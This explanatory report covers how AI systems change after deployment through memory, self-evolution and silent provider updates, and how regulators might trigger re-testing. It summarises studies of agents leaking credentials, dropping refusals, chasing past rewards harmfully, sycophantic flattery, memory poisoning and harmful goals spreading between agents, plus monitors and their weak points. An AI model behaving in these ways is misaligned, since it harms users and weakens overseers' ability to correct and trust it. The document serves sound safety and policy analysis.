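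OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer with access to files and other services, also reorganizes its memory in the background. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* calls this process dreaming. Dreaming scores items from the agent's daily notes, partly by how often the agent has recalled them, and adds the highest-scoring ones to a long-term file that loads at the start of each session. It excludes material from untrusted sources. All memory is stored in plain text, and OpenClaw's documentation says there is "no hidden state".

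### What harmless tasks do to an agent

Most research on memory and safety has involved an attacker. Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked whether an agent becomes less safe just by doing ordinary work. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company, in the months before its collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. Counting an agent's mistakes over time therefore can't show whether the work has made it less safe.

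They therefore kept the requests fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed the first part of a stream of harmless messages, took a snapshot of the resulting memory, and gave the agent 40 requests, or probes, without letting it save anything from them. They repeated this with snapshots 200 interactions apart, and also gave the same probes to the same model with no memory. A violation was unsafe behavior such as leaking private information or making an unauthorized commitment. They counted it as memory-induced only if the agent with memory committed it, the agent without memory did not, and the unsafe content matched something in the retrieved memories.

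The messages came from real Enron mailboxes and from two synthetic offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs. The short-term design returns only the most recent items. Others search the whole history by meaning, and several of these also write summaries.

As the memory grew, the designs that searched broadly reached violation rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 on the synthetic streams. The short-term design's rate stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron mail were lower but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the messages left most of the upward trend in place, so the trend came mainly from how much the agents had stored.

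A broad search is more likely to retrieve something from the wrong context. The registrar's assistant once told a student who was about to graduate that she still needed 75 credits. It had retrieved a message about another student's 45 transfer credits and had probably subtracted them from the 120 needed for a degree. The short-term design avoids many such errors by forgetting, but this also makes it less useful. A company that wants its assistant to remember last year's correspondence has to accept some of this risk or find another way to control it.

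Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose the main probes from requests that had already caused at least one design to fail in a pilot run, so these rates do not estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. They found the same upward trend, at lower rates, on a random sample of requests.

The scoring also inflated the rates. A language model judged which responses were unsafe, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses. The annotator agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had labelled memory-induced. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise every point on the curve equally and so can't create an upward trend, but their own audit gives some reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged about 17% of the safe responses from agents with memory, against about 5% from agents without it. If having a memory leads to more false flags, having a larger one might lead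 to even more.

Their experiment with tool-using agents avoids this problem because it needed no judge. They used unique strings in place of real passwords and keys, then checked whether the strings turned up in the agent's replies, files or logs. The 20 probes were routine developer jobs, such as running a health check by following a note the agent had written earlier. Before each probe, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer conversations.

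They tested seven pairings of a model with an agent platform, either OpenClaw or a similar one called SecLaw. The violation rate rose with memory length in all seven, and no agent flagged the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse fastest and Claude Opus 4.6 changed least. GPT-5.4 reached a rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw (two of 20 jobs) and 0.30 on SecLaw (six of 20).

With only 20 probes, the individual rates are rough, but seven increases out of seven are unlikely to be due to chance. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence as the surrounding text gets longer, and that constant routine discussion of configurations makes credentials seem ordinary. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, any long text might have the same effect, but an agent that loads its memory at the start of each session would still be affected.

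### Catching the error before the agent answers

A memory-induced violation can occur only after the system retrieves something unsuitable, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that inspects the retrieved memories before the agent writes its answer. It checks for mismatches, such as a request about one patient that retrieves another's records. If it predicts a violation, the system can drop the suspicious items, answer without memory or send the request for verification.

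The monitor's recall, the share of real violations it caught, was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the registrar. Its F1 scores were much lower, at 0.692 and 0.573. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and one can work backwards from it:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1).

The monitor missed very little, but about 46% of its alarms for the medical practice and about 60% for the registrar were false.

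A larger share of the alarms would be false in everyday use, where violations are rarer than among the probes. At the medical practice's figures, if 300 of 1,000 probes led to violations, the monitor would catch 291 and raise about 250 false alarms on the other 700. If only 10 of 1,000 everyday requests would lead to a violation, it would catch nearly all 10 but raise about 350 false alarms.

Alarms on about a third of requests may be tolerable if the system responds by answering without memory, though users would lose the benefit of memory on those requests. That would be far too many alarms for a person to check. The monitor's score also depends on the language-model judge, so some of the alarms counted as correct were probably mistakes.

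### Learning the wrong lesson from success

The agents in those tests mostly failed by using the wrong facts. An agent can also save a strategy, which can then affect tasks unrelated to the one it came from. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied self-evolving agents, which use their experience to improve themselves.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarized the strategies that had helped. The researchers did not train the model further or show it anything malicious during these rounds. They then asked it to write harmful code. With the strategies, it refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

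This result comes from one agent on one benchmark. Shao and colleagues compared the agent with one that had no notes, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the strategies in the notes and how much came from putting a long text about completing coding tasks before the request. The distinction hardly matters to a regulator, because an agent of this kind always receives its notes along with the request.

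Shao and colleagues also found that agents often repeat actions that earned good feedback before, even when those actions are wrong for the current case. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose the action that had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. A customer service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent whose reassurance had pleased earlier patients told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, but they report similar results when the agents built their own through simulated conversations.

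### Memories that someone plants

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by getting an agent to save something false or harmful, which researchers call memory poisoning. It differs from an ordinary attack on a chatbot mainly in its timing. Ding and colleagues explain that a planted memory can stay inactive until a later task brings it up, long after the attacker's session has ended. A filter that checks only the current request would miss the planted memory.

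Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, worry that memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that an agent later treats a passing remark as established knowledge. They add that the research doesn't establish how common attacks on agents' memory are in deployed systems. Researchers have begun to build standard tests. *MemEvoBench* (2026), for example, mixes misleading memories with correct ones to test for 36 types of risk in seven fields.

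### Could an agent's goals change too?

In all of these cases the agent has picked up bad information or bad habits. In their essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues predict that memory could also change an agent's goals.

Reflection is one way an agent's values can change. Until recently, anything a chatbot concluded about its own goals disappeared when the chat ended. An agent with memory can save the conclusion and start its next task from there. Subramani and colleagues expect some agents to go through value systematization, Richard Ngo's term for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. Human utilitarians, for example, begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Such a change can be for the better, as when people extend their concern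 to animals, but it can also lead to conclusions that almost everyone would find horrifying.

An agent might not question its goals at all. It could think hard about how to do a job without asking whether the job is worth doing, and developers could train it not to ask. Subramani and colleagues answer that planning already involves deciding whether smaller goals are worth pursuing, and that an agent told to be both helpful and honest will sometimes have to choose between the two. Some developers also want agents to reflect on their values. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them. Subramani and colleagues admit that it is less clear whether an agent would question its highest-level goals, and that several other researchers disagree with them. They offer no experiment in which saved reflections changed an agent's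 values, so that effect remains a prediction.

The other way is for values to spread from agent to agent. Subramani and colleagues expect agents that do similar work to share a memory, because having each learn everything separately would be inefficient. They cite Alex Mallen's argument that values concerned with long-term influence are the most likely to spread, since an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Mallen thinks most such values are dangerous.

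In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave one agent a harmful goal, and the goal reached later agents through persistent memory in 71% of runs without defences. Agents have also passed on ideas that nobody gave them. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) discusses reports that agents in separate evaluations shared information and goals through a message board they had improvised, and that later agents accepted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how evaluators scored the task.

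Two related studies suggest why harmful ideas might persist among agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent may be unlikely to invent a harmful shortcut but quite likely to follow one presented as another agent's established plan, although some agents notice and stop. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that removing an established belief from a group of agents was harder than preventing it. That study concerned beliefs, not values. The claim that harmful values will arise on their own during ordinary use and then spread through a commercial product's shared memory is still a prediction.

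### Why not just delete the bad memories?

Barez points out that stored text is easier to repair than weights. Claude's users can read and edit every topic it has saved. Subramani and colleagues see readable memory as something else monitors can check, because it shows what an agent retained. An operator can also erase all the stored memory and return the agent to the state that testers examined.

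Deletion works well for a single wrong fact, such as a company's old name, but less well for information the agent has already used to write something else. When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, the memories Claude made from it remain until the user deletes those too. To remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any file that mentions it, and disconnect any app that contains it. It can be hard to confirm that the fact is gone. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves some things out and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it.

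Better records would help a system find everything that a deleted message influenced. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes tracking which messages went into each summary, but deleting one message may then mean deleting a whole summary that also drew on many others. According to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), it is an open question how reliably current systems extend a deletion to memories derived from the deleted one. Even a simple deletion can leave copies. *Forget the Lineage* found that one version of mem0 wrote the text of each deleted memory into a history table.

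More basically, the memory store may contain no bad entry to delete. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment, the memories that made tool-using agents less careful had harmless content unrelated to the task, so an operator could read all 20,000 tokens and find nothing wrong. An assistant in a medical practice should have every patient's records in its store, but it makes a mistake when it retrieves one patient's records for someone else. Separate stores for each patient would prevent many of these leaks, but would stop the assistant from answering questions about the practice as a whole.

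An operator also can't rely on another model to read the memories. In the experiment on spreading goals, a model that screened the memories cut the share of runs in which the goal got through from 71% to 34%. The goal still got through in 11% of runs when the researchers disabled the memory tools altogether. Text memory is also easy to copy. Subramani and colleagues prefer it to opaque memory overall, but they point out that an agent whose learning is all in files could reproduce itself without anyone stealing its weights.

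Deleting a memory does not undo what the agent did with it. The agent may have sent an email, changed code or passed the idea on to another agent. Ding and colleagues found that researchers have paid much more attention to storing and retrieving memories than to correcting them. They say the rarest capability is rollback, which means restoring an earlier state and repairing what followed from the bad memory.

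After an accident, investigators would want to know what was in the agent's memory when it acted, which may have changed since. Anthropic's business customers can export Claude's saved memories, but the Enterprise plan's audit log doesn't record members' edits to them. OpenClaw's record of where a memory file came from keeps only the latest change.

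## Updates that users and regulators are not told about

Live training and stored memory change a system through use. Providers also change deployed systems directly, without giving notice that would prompt a new check. Customers may never find out if the product name stays the same.

Providers sometimes serve a new model under an old model's name. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with a newer model, gemini-3.8-flash. Google recorded the switch in its online changelog, but *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) points out that the model's responses did not disclose it. A customer who never checked the changelog would have kept relying on tests of the old model.

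A provider can also keep the same model and change what surrounds it. It can rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt for users on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Providers can also change the routing, which determines the model or server that handles each request, or the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic put its Fable 5 model back into service in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. A provider may also compress a model, for example by storing its weights less precisely, to make it cheaper to run.

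When a system learns in use, its next state depends on what users do, so nobody can fully test it in advance. With most silent updates, the developer can test the finished version before anyone uses it, as Cursor does with its frequent checkpoints. These updates cause problems when nothing triggers a new test, or when people who relied on the old test don't hear that it is out of date.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

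On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it had expected the difference to be subtle.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings can reward agreement because people sometimes prefer answers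 that agree with them. The imaginary CodeBot learned to give in to its users in much the same way, but in this case OpenAI had chosen the reward and reviewed the result.

OpenAI did check the update before launch. Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but its launch process didn't include a test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

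OpenAI therefore had good results but also a vague unease when it released the update. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results were good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These details come from OpenAI alone, but most make the company look bad, which makes them easier to believe.

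Notice would have helped once the update was out. Someone who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice would have known why it had suddenly become so agreeable, and outside researchers could have rerun their own tests on the first day. But notice alone would not have prevented this failure, because the update passed the tests OpenAI had.

### Where the goblins came from

A year later, OpenAI reported that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025.

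The cause was an optional personality called Nerdy. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt, which asked for playful language, was only part of the explanation. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem.

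OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. During training, creature words also became more common without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found many of these words in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training data and strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

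GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so it added an instruction to its coding app, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people noticed the instruction before OpenAI published its explanation.

The goblins arrived with new models under new names, so they were not strictly a silent update, but they are still good evidence about what tests miss. Few changes in behaviour are easier to measure than how often a model uses a word, yet OpenAI says no failing test pointed to the problem. It first counted the goblins while checking complaints from users that the model was overfamiliar, because a safety researcher who had come across a few asked to include them. A growing tendency to play down medical symptoms would be much harder to spot, because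 there is no single word to count and each answer might look reasonable on its own.

The case also shows why it isn't enough to test only the part of a product that the developer meant to change. A tester who heard that OpenAI had adjusted one optional personality would naturally test that personality, but a third of the mentions of goblins appeared outside it. OpenAI's evidence concerns a verbal habit, so it doesn't show that harmful behaviour spreads as easily, although the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that some harmful behaviour can.

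### One line in a system prompt

A product can get worse without any change to its model's weights. In early 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning and told users in the product. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line. It now plans to run a broad set of tests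 on every change to the prompt.

None of this affected Anthropic's API, the interface other companies' software uses to access its models. A government institute that tested the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders have tried to detect such changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about the same as random guessing.

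Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the June version of GPT-4 being less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. That is a change in propensity, so the drop doesn't mean the model had lost the ability to do arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues object that the two versions were explicitly different, so the study can't show whether a provider alters a model it presents as unchanged. They add that such comparisons take thousands of queries, which makes constant monitoring expensive.

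*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a statistical one. An auditor collects responses from an API and from a reference copy of the model, or from the same API at an earlier date, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. In the notation introduced earlier, the question is whether

p(· | z₀, x) = p(· | z₁, x)

for the prompts x that the auditor cares about, where z₀ and z₁ are the two states being compared. Some providers' copies of open-weight models differed more from the published weights than an entirely different model would have.

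Chauvin and colleagues made this kind of test cheap enough to run every hour. They send a model the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over a set of requests from each period and compute

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

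where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. A large S suggests that the model has changed. A single letter is enough because fine-tuning and compression typically affect all the weights, and so shift the response to almost any input. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year.

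The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where a provider serves a particular model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

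Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. In a follow-up, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needed only the text. They search for inputs on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens, then use a very low temperature, the setting that controls randomness. If one token's score is higher by δ, the odds in its favour at temperature T are

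e^(δ/T) to 1.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one of them by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the odds in favor of that token become about 1.05 to 1, which is hard to notice. At 0.01, they become about 148 to 1, so the model almost never picks the other token.

The team used this method to find eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

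These monitors can't distinguish changes that matter from those that don't, so new graphics hardware and a new model can both set off an alarm. Detection is also harder if a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that two earlier tests, once calibrated to tolerate the different ways honest providers run a model, could not detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

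An auditor has to measure behaviour to learn whether a change matters. Facchini asked the same dated version of GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. The model answered 5,400 requests in September 2025 and the same number a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over White American ones disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), but no single change passed the strictest test. The cause remains unknown, partly because there is no record of which model produced the 2025 responses.

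*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a much larger swing. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5, reached through the API, showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in long conversations with simulated users, some of whom were developing delusions. In October the balance had reversed. GPT-4o changed little between the two tests, which suggests that the procedure was stable. The comparison uses only 14 prompts, but it shows how quickly a safety result can go out of date. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI can point the ChatGPT-5 model name at updated versions, so the swing doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise.

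### What a fixed version name guarantees

Many providers offer both aliases, which always lead to the newest version of a model, and fixed names, which lead to one snapshot. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that its dated snapshots do not change. It later specified in its documentation that each snapshot's weights stay fixed, but that it can change the request router, the safety classifiers and the way the system selects tokens, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

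Facchini compared the policies of six firms and found that four offer fixed names for model versions, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the version itself will stay the same. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. No contract Facchini examined guarantees a stable model.

When a model's behavior changes but its name doesn't, researchers may be too quick to infer that someone replaced the model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026 and calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. But a change in the surrounding infrastructure could also explain the difference. Each month had only eight runs, and all eight in June gave exactly zero, which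 a measurement fault could also produce.

Providers also retire the models behind fixed names. OpenAI says it gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it gave three months for the version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini tested. Mistral also gave three months instead of its stated six. In New York City, a bias audit of a hiring tool can serve as evidence for up to a year, which is longer than any notice period Facchini found.

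### How much should providers announce?

Providers have good reasons to make frequent changes with little notice. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI quickly changed its system prompt, which reduced the harm before the full rollback was complete. ChatGPT-5's behaviour also improved between August and October. Requiring notice before every change would have delayed such fixes. Detailed notices about a new filter could also help attackers get around it.

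Users would probably ignore most of the notices anyway, since there could be up to 144 a month for a coding tool. Even a notice about an important change may have little effect. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level, it explained the change in the product and later added reminders that users could raise the setting. Most users kept the lower default, and Anthropic restored the old one after complaints.

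This argument is convincing against notifying everyone about everything, but weak against keeping a complete log. Facchini proposes that every response include the model name the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint, a code that changes when the system does. Software could check the fingerprint and rerun a company's tests when it changes, so nobody would need to read a notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) similarly proposes that customers write down what they require of a model and test updates against those requirements.

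Facchini would also require providers to announce changes to a model, and would have auditors repeat their work after such changes instead of at fixed intervals. Chauvin and colleagues want providers to disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause. That standard makes sense for a log, but a duty to notify regulators needs a higher threshold, which depends partly on how the law defines a major change. Urgent fixes need not wait for approval. A provider could log them immediately and explain them a few days later, as OpenAI did after its rollback.

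A log is useful only if it covers the whole system. Facchini found that Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while the model name in its responses stayed the same. This may be ordinary variation between runs, but if Anthropic had changed a filter or setting, users could not have learned of it from the model name.

Providers also can't log changes they don't know about. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's responses worse (InfoQ, 2025). They went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said only that it had identified the causes and taken steps to address them. It published an explanation five days later. Outside monitoring might have detected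 the bugs sooner, but cheap tests are most likely to miss faults that affect only some requests.

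## When a changed system counts as a new one

Every gate needs a re-test trigger, a rule stating how much change or elapsed time requires a system to pass the gate again. Without one, a provider could log every change it makes without deciding which changes call for a new safety test.

Drug regulators have an easier version of this problem. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that the US Food and Drug Administration mostly regulates molecules, which are easy to identify. The agency can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. With AI, any company along the supply chain can fine-tune a model or put new software around it, and either step can change the risks. This makes it hard to say when a product is new. Learning from accidents is also hard, since two incident reports about "the same" assistant may describe different systems.

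### Possible triggers

The simplest trigger for retesting is a new name. Anyone can check for one, but the provider decides when to change the name. Google answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with a newer model, so customers who waited for the name to change would not have repeated their tests.

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is harder to manipulate. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know in advance which changes will need a test. But behaviour can change a great deal with little or no training compute. Fan and colleagues' model repaired itself in a few hours on one GPU, and an agent that writes itself a new instruction uses no training compute.

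A time limit covers every kind of change, including those nobody has noticed, but it can come too late. Composer could go through 144 checkpoints in 30 days, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was released and withdrawn within a week. Shorter intervals leave less time for testing. Anthropic once repeated its main safety evaluations every three months. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) says it finished one round three days late, which gave staff time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

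A measured change in behaviour is the trigger for treating a system as new that is closest to what matters. It is also the most expensive to test for, and it can detect changes only in the behaviours that someone chose to measure.

A change of purpose can matter even if the system itself stays the same. An assistant that is safe enough for drafting emails may be a poor judge of job applicants. A rule that counts a system as new when its purpose changes would cover that switch, but it wouldn't cover any of the changes to CodeBot, which was still a coding assistant after six months.

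### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The strictest product rules in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new and needs another assessment.

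*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the definition. The change must come after release and must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". It must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The Act therefore combines behaviour with purpose, and it makes no difference whether the weights, the memory or a filter changed. But the Act doesn't define how large an effect on compliance must be for a changed system to count as new. CERRE gives several borderline cases. An employer might regularly retrain its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly change how well it works for different demographic groups. The employer might also lower the passing score on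 the vendor's settings page, which changes the risks without changing any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the software's underlying general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines, and CERRE suggests that they include lists of examples and, where feasible, numerical thresholds.

Checking one product at a time can also miss harm. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The second system now receives scores that mean something slightly different from those its provider tested it on, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has modified it. Agents that read one another's notes could have the same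 problem.

When a changed product needs a new assessment, the EU's general guide to product rules lets the manufacturer skip tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This is sensible for a machine with separate parts, but it is harder to apply to a language model because a habit can spread beyond the part that the developer changed, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did.

*Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, also exempts changes that result from a system learning in use, if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. This gives a provider that expects its product to learn a reason to describe the expected changes broadly.

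By June 2026, EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028 but had not formally adopted the postponement. CERRE, writing after that agreement, uses the same definition of substantial modification.

### The EU's rule for general-purpose models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the life of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, begins with its first large training run. Anything the provider does to the model later "forms part of the same model's lifecycle", so no update by the provider creates a new model.

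Providers of the most advanced models must assess serious risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. This avoids much of the argument about which version is new, but it doesn't settle how much testing each checkpoint should get when a provider produces thirty in a month. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

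Under a separate Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this means the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

That is a very high threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train one of the most advanced models, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations. A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than a century to reach it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify, and its *General FAQ* presents the threshold as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models. The threshold may be reasonable as a rule about paperwork, but it is a poor guide to safety, because far less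 fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

A user's own copy could fall under either rule. The Commission notes that who counts as having modified a model may depend on who controls the weights, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API. If a provider keeps a personal version of the weights for each user on its own servers, its duty of continuous assessment probably extends to those versions. If users keep the weights on their own computers, they would count as having made the modifications, and almost none of them would reach the threshold.

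The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) concerns providers of the most advanced models "and not AI systems". A chatbot's notes about its users belong to the system, so the code does not clearly cover them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that companies should update their safety frameworks after significant changes in a model "or its environment", which could include new tools or a new kind of memory. But a framework describes a company's general procedures, and revising it is not the same as testing the product again.

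### Rules that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers must also summarize in the report how they assessed catastrophic risks.

The enacted text of *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) never defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in a published framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. From 2027 a state department will review several of the law's definitions every year, but the review does not cover this phrase.

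Leaving the decision to developers has some advantages, since they know their systems better than legislators do and can improve a bad definition quickly. They also have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework, so outsiders can at least object. But a developer can also rewrite a trigger it finds inconvenient. Companies revise their safety policies often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) listed OpenAI's policy at version 2, Google DeepMind's at version 3.0 and Anthropic's at version 2.2. By July 2026 Anthropic's had reached version 3.4.

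Anthropic has substantially changed what triggers a new assessment as it has revised its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for better training methods as well as the amount of compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used elapsed time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their combined effect.

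Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". This trigger depends only on capability, so a new version with the same abilities but weaker refusals would not meet it. For internal models, the trigger is a significant increase in certain risks, and a change in propensity could count.

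Growing memory, daily checkpoints and personal copies would fare differently under these rules.

| | An agent's memory grows | The developer ships a checkpoint every day | One user's copy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Same conditions | Same conditions, but it may be unclear who made the change |
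| EU, general-purpose models | No new model | No new model, but risk assessment continues | New duties for an outside modifier, usually only above a third of the original compute |
| California's SB 53 | Depends on the developer's definition | Depends on the developer's definition | Doubtful, since the developer may not have deployed a new version |
| Anthropic's policy | No separate analysis | Separate analysis only if a checkpoint is significantly more capable | No separate analysis |

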